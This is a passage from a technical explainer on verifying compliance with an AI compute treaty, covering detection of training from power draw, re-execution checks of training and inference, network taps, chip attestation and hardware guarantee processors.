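This is only a rough illustration, because it rests on a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks (a 95% interval). For the whole site, that means between about 290 and 63,000 false alarms an hour.

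The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the one false alarm occurred. The imagined site is supposed to be serving customers, and the test covered only 28 minutes of that kind of work. Kimpson calculates that a chip with no false alarms in 28 minutes could still have a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean 630,000 an hour across the site. The test shows that the method can detect training quickly, but it provides very little evidence about how many false alarms a working data centre would produce.

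Counting alarms across the whole site could make false alarms much less of a problem. A training run large enough to matter uses many chips for days or weeks, while a false alarm affects one chip and soon ends. In Kimpson's idle periods, false alarms took up at most about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, around 100 of the site's chips would be in false alarm at any moment. A secret training run on a thousand chips would add roughly 1,000 persistent alarms. Inspectors could ignore individual alarms and act only when the total stayed well above its usual level.

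This pooling works only if false alarms on different chips are mostly independent, and at a real site they might not be. An update to the software that serves customers could change the power pattern on all 100,000 chips at once and trigger false alarms on all of them. The verifier would then need a new reference and would have to decide what to believe in the meantime. Nobody has tested pooling of this kind. Kimpson monitored one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari never ran more than eight together.

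A verifier could also monitor fewer chips. As with the sampling of serial numbers, 300 chips picked at random would very probably include at least one of 1,000 chips used for training. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, 300 probes would produce about 34 false alarms an hour. But an operator who knew which chips had probes could keep forbidden work off them, so inspectors would have to move the probes unpredictably or hide which ones were active.

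### The rhythm of training in a building's electricity

A meter on the building's power supply would avoid the need for thousands of probes. In conventional large-scale training, all the chips calculate together, pause to combine their gradients, and resume, often about once a second. An H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that 100,000 H100s working in step could make a site's demand swing by 67 megawatts, nearly half the IT power of the imagined site.

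These swings are a known engineering problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. When most of the chips work on one training run, the swings are large enough that they could destabilise the electricity grid.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, investigated whether a verifier could use this rhythm to detect training. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of the effects on the grid. In that model, power drops by about 30% in each pause, a more cautious assumption than the 80% drop for a single H100. They had to build the model of inference themselves.

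In each simulation, one large job took up 90% of the building's peak computing power and eight small jobs shared the rest. The software had to tell whether the large job was training or inference. It divided five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculated the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second in each frame. Training produces one frequency that stays prominent from frame to frame, while inference does not, because customers' requests start and finish at irregular times.

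The line can drift, because the whole run waits for its slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. The software therefore searched for the best path through the frames, scoring each path as

score = (total prominence along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

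The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Existing utility readings are far too infrequent. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined half-hourly figures for 96 British data-centre sites and found usage rising during training runs, but showing the rhythm would take at least 3,600 times as many readings.

A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues solved this by pooling the windows. For each one, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that scored at least as high. They then converted p into

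e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiplied the results together as the day went on. If no large run is taking place, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so e averages 1. The chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, provided the windows are independent. An ordinary window usually gives an e below 1 and pulls the product down. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 gives an e of about 35, so two in a row are enough to pass 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms.

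Pooling also helped against disguises. The most effective one hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but within a day the test had flagged 87% of the runs that used it. In an experiment with a small language model, this disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train the model to the same quality. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

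The tracker detects a regular rhythm in power use, which is not quite the same as detecting training. Servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of questions overnight, may also show a regular rhythm, and a training run without regular pauses could show none. Every method in this section would also miss a site that only generated answers for reinforcement learning done elsewhere.

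A steady reading at the building's meter doesn't show that the site is running inference, because operators already smooth out the swings from training to protect the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that keeps Meta's chips drawing power during the pauses. It removed the training swings from the site's power demand completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. With *EasyRider*'s power supply, the 80% drop would reach the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds.

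When batteries or similar equipment smooth the power draw, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between that equipment and the chips. That wouldn't work for Meta's method, which acts on the chips themselves. An agreement that relied on building-level power measurements would have to specify how operators may smooth their power draw and how inspectors could measure it without the smoothing.

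A building's meter is also of little use for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a utility could see a steady 10-megawatt load, but that many other users have similar loads and an operator can generate its own electricity.

### How much computing could a power reading miss?

Measuring energy seems a promising way to limit hidden work, since every calculation uses energy. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training needs three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an operator cannot avoid this without giving up the training. If each operation used a fixed amount of energy, a verifier could use the electricity meter to work out how much computation had been done.

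The energy a chip uses per operation isn't fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100. The most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, but even among 16-bit operations the energy varied by a factor of two, mainly because of the values being multiplied. An inspector who sees only the total energy use therefore can't tell a small number of high-energy operations from a large number of low-energy ones.

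They then derived the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out, even if the verifier knew that the declared work had really run and in which number format. Two things limit it. The energy for the hidden work has to fit within the uncertainty about what the declared work should have used, and the work itself has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of what the machine could do in total, the limit is the smaller of

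2.14 × h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h),

where h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The first expression grows with h because more declared work creates more uncertainty about energy. The second shrinks because less time is left over. It contains a 2 because hidden work in 8-bit numbers could run twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit numbers.

The worst case for the verifier is at h = 0.42, where the two are equal at 1.16. A machine that is 42% occupied with declared work could then, in theory, also be doing 116% of what the whole machine could do at 16 bits, and a meter would not rule it out. This bound combines several worst cases that may not be possible at the same time. In actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide 41%, so the true figure for their chips lies between 41% and 116%. Both ends are far too high for a treaty. The same three researchers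 therefore conclude that a power meter may be good at revealing that a large conventional training run is under way, but is poor at showing how much computing took place.

The bound would fall to about 34% if the verifier could measure how much energy the declared work needs by rerunning it on trusted chips. The verifier would also need to know how fast the operator's chips were running, because voltage rises with speed, and chips use more energy per operation at higher voltages. No deployable method can yet establish that speed independently. Without it, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would stay near 100%.

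The bound falls to 5.9% with further assumptions about what kind of work the operator might be hiding and how much power an idle chip draws. If that figure carried over to the imagined site, it would equal the work of 5,900 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit in about five days. So even in the best case, which requires the verifier to be able to repeat the declared work, power measurements leave room for a prohibited training run.

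## Can a declared computation be checked by repeating part of it?

A verifier can check a declared computation by repeating it on a second machine. Given the same program, data and starting weights, that machine should get the same or very nearly the same result. A match is evidence about which model and data the operator used, which power readings cannot provide.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme based on this idea, and later proposals still borrow from it. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Each chip would pause at random moments to save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The chip's built-in software would also compute a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot but doesn't reveal its contents. For every training run, the operator would keep a record of the settings, the training data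 in the order it was used, and regular copies of all the weights (checkpoints).

Inspectors would then pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering, read the hashes and ask for the matching snapshots and training records. They would repeat parts of the training to test whether the record leads to the snapshot. The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew when one was due could load other weights just before it. One snapshot can be enough to expose a run, because even the part of a model on a single chip contains millions of numbers, and a different run would have practically no chance of producing the same ones.

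Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. At a site with 100,000 H100s, enforcing a limit of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 770 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within a month of its end. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year for the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, or one for every 13 chips. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that enforcing the 10^25 limit would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

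The scheme is still a design, and many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. Its other parts, sampling and re-execution, don't depend on snapshots.

### How many records to check

Suppose an operator submits a log of its work and a share f of the records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − f, and n such records are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

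1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of records are false, as in the earlier check of serial numbers, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one false record. This chance is the same whether the log has a million records or a billion, so a larger site need not require more checks. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft from a MIRI researcher, gives 3,000 as the corresponding sample size for a violation rate of 0.1%.

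The formula assumes that the operator hands over the log, or at least hashes of it, before learning which records the verifier will pick. It also assumes that the check always detects a false record. If it misses half of them, 300 samples find a 1% violation only 78% of the time. The check must also reliably pass honest records. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, a sample of 300 from an honest operator would produce about three false alarms.

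Another assumption is that f measures something the verifier cares about. f counts records, but one record could cover a single chatbot answer and another a month of training. If each record stood for the same amount of computing, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would make up about 0.046% of a year's work at the imagined site. The verifier would need about 6,600 samples to find it with 95% confidence.

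### Repeating a stretch of training

Repeating an entire training run would cost as much as the original. Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021, called proof-of-learning, for a different purpose: letting developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. As Shavit describes it, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, trains from it for k steps on the recorded data, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the next checkpoint in the record. The segment passes if

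distance between repeated and recorded weights < ε,

where ε allows for small differences between machines. If the verifier repeats ten segments out of 1,000, it does 1% of the original work.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed the check. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop a thief who had only the finished model. A treaty verifier has a harder problem, because an operator hiding a forbidden run has the complete true record to start from and might use more computing on the forgery than on the training.

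Choi and colleagues studied this version of the problem in 2023 and called it proof-of-training-data. Baker and colleagues build on that work and divide the problem into two properties of a training record. A record is faithful if running the declared program gives the claimed results, which is all that re-execution tests. It is unique if nobody could practically have produced it without doing the declared training.

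A verifier who repeats only a sample of a run's segments can miss a simple forgery. An operator could take the start of a permitted run and attach the end of a forbidden one. Every segment would reproduce correctly except the one where the two runs join. If the record had 10,000 segments, a random sample of 300 would include that segment only 3% of the time. The verifier therefore also needs a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

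Operators could also choose training data that steers the weights towards a target they had picked beforehand. Choi and colleagues counter this by having the starting weights and data order chosen at random, through a procedure the operator can't control. They also test whether a checkpoint fits the batches that supposedly came just before it especially well, as it should, because a model fits its most recent training data better than other data.

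Baker and colleagues describe another attack, in which a program labelled as training could copy finished weights that the operator had hidden in the "data". Rerunning the program would not expose this, because it would give the same result every time. They suggest requiring the code to consist of separate forward-pass, backward-pass and update functions. The verifier could then replace the backward pass with its own version and see whether the result changes.

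These defences are sensible, but the experiments behind them are limited, and none has been proven to stop new attacks. The random data order also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training. Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage because the operator must submit its record without knowing all the tests, including ones not yet invented, so a record forged in 2026 might fail a test developed in 2028.

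### Why honest answers may not match

To check inference, a verifier can run a random sample of prompts through the declared model and compare its answers with the operator's. The answers often differ even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

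The cause is rounding. If a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers for each result, so the order can still change the result. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

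These differences are usually too small to affect the answer. Occasionally, two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, and rounding determines which is chosen. Every later token is then based on different preceding text, and the two answers become increasingly different.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the drift by feeding the operator's finished answer into the verifier's copy of the model. At each position, the verifier computes which token its copy would have picked, given the operator's text so far. This also saves time, because a model typically processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

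Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, which would add another source of mismatches. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same ones. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, Karvonen and colleagues calculated

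gap = total score of the verifier's token − total score of the operator's token.

Rounding tends to produce small gaps, while a different model or setting produces larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest runs on trusted machines. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly tell a declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. It worked less well when the honest runs came from two types of chip. The extra rounding noise made a small change in the randomness setting hard to detect for one model.

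Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal results, which exposed the same compression within two tokens. However, an operator could write any text and then compute a valid fingerprint for it, so a matching fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but not that the model generated it.

### From nearly equal to exactly equal

A match rate of 98% is enough to tell one model from another, but an operator could smuggle out data in the remaining 2% of tokens by choosing between two acceptable options for each. The imagined site writes about 2 trillion tokens a day, so hiding one bit in each of those tokens would carry out 5 gigabytes a day, enough to leak a 200-gigabyte model in 40 days.

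Most of this uncertainty is avoidable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran widely used inference software on rented Nvidia chips and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever certain conditions stayed the same. The exceptions came from code in which different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found such code only in some software for models with weights compressed to whole numbers.

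To repeat a computation exactly, the verifier needs to know the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model across chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size normally changes while the system is running, and recording it takes one extra number per forward pass.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on one of the two main components of a layer in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

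Exact repetition also makes rounding errors useful as evidence. If an operator adds undeclared requests to a batch, the rounding of the declared answers may change, and a re-run with the declared batch size would then not match them. This doesn't always work. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the results when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 software gives the same results for any batch size, which makes re-execution easier but means that rounding can't reveal added requests.

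The amount of computing needed is tiny. Cankaya's example is a sample of 3,200 requests to a model with 100 billion active weights, averaging 6,000 tokens each. Checking them takes

2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP,

which the imagined site could do in about a twentieth of a second. The sample has a 96% chance of including a false record if 0.1% of the records are false.

All of this applies to inference. In training, the backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although predictable alternatives exist and DeepSeek uses them. One reader of Cankaya's overview objected that repeating training exactly would force operators to freeze their whole software stack or constantly recheck it. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, and said elsewhere in the discussion that verifying training is a different problem that should probably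 come later.

A failed match could mean that the operator cheated, recorded the wrong batch size or had a faulty chip. Cankaya's overview proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical errors, but leaves open how to settle disputes. This is a serious gap, because an operator could blame a real violation on a malfunction.

### Declared work that isn't AI

AI chips can also simulate the weather or screen molecules for new medicines. Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such programs from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots. If 10% of the chips at the imagined site were exempt, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 40 hours.

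A verifier could check some of this work by repeating part of it. A weather simulation can save its state at regular intervals, so the verifier could start from a randomly chosen state and recompute the next one. If a program screens a million molecules, the verifier could repeat the calculation for a few hundred of them.

A match would show that the submitted program produces the declared results, but the operator could still have hidden a training run inside what it calls a weather simulation. Someone therefore has to examine the code, possibly with the help of an AI model, and every new kind of program needs its own checks. Baker and colleagues also mention easier options. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or use a neural network for the task so that the checks for AI apply. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show the verifier everything.

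### Catching the data as it passes

An operator with time to prepare could fake a convincing log after the fact. A network tap makes this harder by copying data as it travels between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting taps on every cable leaving a cluster to hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator must produce data that matches them. The operator can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap isn't sending out anything else.

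Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at one level of the network captures traffic at that level and anything going higher, but misses traffic between machines below it. Links between chips carry the most detail, at around a terabyte per second, while links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second. At these speeds a one-terabyte drive would fill in ten seconds or less, so taps there would have to record random samples.

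Cankaya's overview mostly avoids these links by putting the taps at the edge of a pod of a few hundred chips, where they capture prompts, answers and files but not the traffic inside the pod. This suits inference well. The taps would also record the frequent deliveries of new weights that can reveal reinforcement learning.

Training is harder to enclose, since the boundary may have to surround the whole cluster. If a run spans several data centres, the links between them carry far more data than a chatbot's text output. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random, and expects very large clusters to make multi-site runs unnecessary. That expectation seems optimistic now that Google and Nvidia have both trained models across distant sites.

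If the taps capture everything that leaves a pod, and the verifier can trace all of it to declared work, an operator might train a secret model but couldn't get it out. The operator might try to send data by radio or through the power lines instead. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 200-gigabyte model would need about 50 years to leak, but the same channel could carry around 5 million tokens of text a day, enough for the results of secret experiments.

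### A machine that rivals can both use

Repeating a computation requires the operator's weights, data and customers' prompts. An AI company would not hand these to a rival government, and a verifier would not accept a re-run on machines that only the operator controls. Shavit proposes using a small "trusted cluster" that both sides have inspected and that is cut off from all networks. The operator first gives the verifier hashes of its records. It then loads the actual records into the cluster, which repeats the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed.

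Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order". Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip so well that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss it. According to Cankaya's overview, three decades of work on electronics that both sides of a nuclear agreement could trust have produced only extremely simple devices.

Cankaya's own design doesn't need a chip that every party trusts. Three small clusters would stand in the operator's building, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would repeat the same work on the same data, and a result could leave only if all three outputs matched. Fast AI chips are too complex to inspect fully, so a much simpler device would give them the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed result. A compromised chip couldn't fake a match because it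 wouldn't have the result it needed to copy.

This arrangement needs exact repetition, because rounding differences might otherwise make honest clusters disagree. A malicious cluster could also leak one bit about the secret data to the verifier by deliberately returning a wrong answer and causing an interruption. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, might eventually replace the cluster. Karvonen and colleagues dismiss them as impractical, citing an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya's overview estimates 13 minutes from the same measurements. The longer estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a verifier checking a finished answer needs only one pass over the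 whole text. If each proof took 13 minutes, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 a day, more than enough for random sampling. But these proofs use whole numbers, so their results don't exactly match the rounded arithmetic of real AI chips. Combining them with Cankaya's imitation of that rounding is an unsolved problem.

The parts of such a system are at very different stages.

| Part | What exists in 2026 |
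|---|---|
| Statistical checks on inference | Free software that works with a common inference program and can already spot-check companies serving open models |
| Exact re-execution of inference | A working program for one small model, not yet optimised for speed |
| Re-execution of training | Limited experiments, with several known forgeries |
| Network taps | Commercial products, which stock exchanges already use; the version for rival states is what *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) calls a "schematic design" |
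| Removal of hidden signals from network traffic | A prototype on a reprogrammed network switch |
| Jointly secured cluster | A design; nuclear inspectors have simpler devices that analyse a warhead and report only pass or fail |

The network tap's designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Adding up to the whole site

However many results match, re-execution can't reveal work that the operator left out of its log. For that, the verifier needs compute accounting.

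Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this in chip-hours. The verifier counts the chips and the hours they were running, for which power meters may help. It then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation).

At 35% of the H100's 8-bit peak, the earlier example of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP training run explains about 3.6 million chip-hours.

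The remaining hours are the margin in which an operator could hide something. If 5% of the site's 6 × 10^24 FLOP a day is unaccounted for, that leaves

0.05 × 6 × 10^24 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day,

and a run of 10^25 FLOP fits in about 33 days. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 fits in a little over three. To leave no room for such a run in a whole year, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.046% of the computing, equivalent to 46 of the 100,000 chips.

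Probably no one could get close to that, mainly because of the utilisation figure. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the verifier assumes 35% for a training run, but the operator's engineers have secretly reached 40%. The run then needs only seven-eighths of the declared time. The operator could use the other eighth, at the same 40%, to finish a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days.

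The verifier could assume the highest utilisation anyone might achieve, but then an honest operator with less efficient software couldn't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its software, though between rival states that would mean giving technical help to a competitor.

An operator could also exaggerate how much work it did. It might claim to have answered the same question a million times when it had stored the first answer and sent out copies. Re-running the computation would not reveal this, because the answers would match. Requiring operators to reuse stored answers wherever reasonable would deal with this problem. Baker and colleagues think it would be harder to catch an operator that declares a program containing useless calculations but never runs those calculations.

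If the operator declares chips idle, the verifier may be able to check them without relying on estimates. It could fill their memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces, with a deadline too short to fetch them from elsewhere. A chip that returns the right data in time has no room left for a model. Cankaya's overview estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its built-in drives. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun early experiments. The test can't run alongside declared work, because the random data would leave no room for the permitted model.

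## Can the chip itself report what it ran?

A verifier who uses power meters or re-execution has to infer from outside what a chip did. The chip handles every instruction, so a record it kept and signed could in principle be much more precise. The closest commercially available feature is attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it is running.

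### From a secret key to a signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how attestation works on its chips. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the process for the H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, the software a computer uses to control the chip.

In the factory, the manufacturer burns a different secret key into microscopic fuses on each chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, which others can use to check the chip's signatures.

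When the chip starts up, it checks its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. In this process, called secure boot, each component checks Nvidia's digital signature on the next before letting it run. The chip then combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to produce another key, which it uses only to sign reports.

To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number, as in a location check. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates back to Nvidia, and checks with Nvidia's servers that no certificate has been withdrawn. It then downloads the expected hashes from Nvidia and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

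### What the report leaves out

Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, a set of features that isolate and encrypt a customer's program and data so that the machine's owner can't read or alter them. The customer checks the chip's report before sending anything secret. A treaty verifier, by contrast, needs to learn about a program that the operator chose, on a machine that the operator may also own. Confidential computing can hinder the verifier, because it encrypts traffic that a network tap would otherwise copy.

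Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the 31 items that can appear in the result for a single chip. They include the model, a unique identifier, the firmware version, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the hashes match. None of them concerns the program, the model's weights, or whether the chip is training. The result doesn't directly cover the whole driver either, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

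The ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server can fill part of the gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, with confidential computing switched on, the CPU's hardware signs a measurement (a hash) of the software loaded at launch. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that wraps an ordinary application and handles attestation for it. If the operator of the 100,000-chip site ran one fixed program for serving customers, a verifier who had examined that program could recognise its hash.

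But AI programs are often general tools that load more code after they start. A machine could launch with an approved hash and load a training script an hour later. Frequent checks don't solve this. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network whose machines repeat their attestation about every 72 minutes, but each new report would still match the approved hash if the approved software allowed the script to run.

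| What a verifier might ask | Can current attestation answer it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with approved firmware? | Yes, if the verifier trusts the maker | Independent checks on the maker |
| Which program did the server start? | Sometimes, through the CPU | Software that can't load unapproved code later |
| Is the chip training a model? | No | A trustworthy check of code and data |
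| Has the operator reported all the chip's work? | No | A tally that the operator can't reset |
| What was the output for? | No | Evidence from outside the chip |

### What a chip would need to certify a workload

The simplest addition is a meter. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that count clock cycles or another measure of activity and sign the total. This would help with compute accounting because the verifier would no longer have to guess how heavily the chips were used.

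H100s already have counters for operations, memory traffic and communication with other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a cheating operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. Even with accurate counts, a verifier would know only how much work was done, not whether 10^24 FLOP went to serving customers or training a new model.

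Baker and colleagues outline how a chip could issue a workload certificate, a signed statement that particular code and data produced a particular model or output. Secure boot would ensure that the AI chips and CPUs run system software the verifier has approved. When loading a job, the operator would have to declare whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software would check this declaration against the code and how data moves between chips. In training, for instance, the chips repeatedly combine their results for every weight, and the finished weights are the cluster's main output. The software could also run any required test, such as a safety evaluation, and would then sign the result.

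Nobody has yet worked out how to make the comparison reliable. An operator could disguise trained weights as harmless output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that none arrives from outside. O'Gara and colleagues add that when many chips share a training run, only some of them may handle the input data. *PAL*M* (2026) offers a partial solution, a framework that works across CPUs and AI chips and uses a type of hash that can track a dataset through processing and training.

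The certificates also have to be complete, since an operator could delete the one for a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count the certificates it issues and keep the count in storage the operator can't alter. If a chip had issued 412 certificates and the operator handed over 411, the verifier would know one was missing. Another counter could record any time the chip spent running without the approved software. The chips would also have to check one another, because an operator might wire unapproved chips into an approved cluster and use them for unrecorded work.

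A working system of this kind would cover three of the four checks: accurate descriptions, permitted uses, and no undeclared work on known chips. It would not detect 5,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse, because nobody would ask for their certificates. For hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose chips that block forbidden work wherever they are located.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

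*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to a separate device. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses.

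Suppose 1,000 chips at the imagined site train a model. Each guarantee processor would record its chip's share of the work, and the processors would combine their signed records into one statement, for example that the run used less than 10^24 FLOP. The verifier would not learn the exact total or anything about the model's design.

The processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a training run at a set size unless the operator had a licence to continue, or encrypt a finished model so that only approved devices could run it. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a group of states could set these rules. To keep the rules and security fixes current, a guarantee processor could block its chip if the owner did not install an update about every three months.

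A separate processor should be easier to trust than an AI chip because it can be simpler and its design can be public. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that different parties could design and make the processor and the enclosure. However, Ansari found no published estimate of how much performance the chip would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor.

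The rules would also have to concern something the device can observe. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws in other software. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) similarly says that attestation can establish that a certain model used a certain amount of computing, but not whether the result did harm.

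### Trusting the designer and the factory

Nvidia vouches for the keys, signs the firmware and supplies the expected hashes. A US regulator might accept that. A Chinese inspector would have to consider whether Nvidia, under pressure from the US government, had made chips that could sign false reports, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

Baker and colleagues think both sides could remove some of this dependence. The verifier could replace the designer as the party that approves firmware, and the two sides could work out the expected hashes together by simulating an honest start-up. To check the hardware, they could take apart a random sample of chips, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the disclosed design.

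A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Scher and Thiergart's warning that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss some changes also applies here. Inspection seems more realistic for a small guarantee processor with a public design, but a state would still be relying on finding something the other side had every reason to hide.

### The operator has the chip

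Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. That may be reasonable for a company renting chips from a cloud provider, but it is a serious gap if the attacker is a government with its own laboratories and 100,000 chips to practise on. *PAL*M* cites work from 2025 in which researchers broke the physical protection of some commercial secure processors.

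Ansari replies that the chips only need to reveal tampering, which is easier than preventing it. Inspectors could seal the servers, watch them with cameras and examine a random sample. Each chip also has its own key, so an operator who extracted one key could forge reports only for that chip.

This reply works less well for flaws that an operator can exploit through software, because one flaw might affect all the chips at once without breaking any seals. Gu and colleagues found, and reported to Nvidia, that some of the information accompanying commands to the H100 travels unencrypted. Someone who controls the server could alter this information to repeat, reorder or skip commands, but not change their content. Such flaws are not rare. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind.

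### Chips already in use

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the generation that includes the H100, so its older AI chips lack it. An H100 can sign a report about itself, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service accepts signed reports only from newer chips. No chip on sale has all the features that workload certificates need. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing those at the imagined site alone would cost $3 billion.

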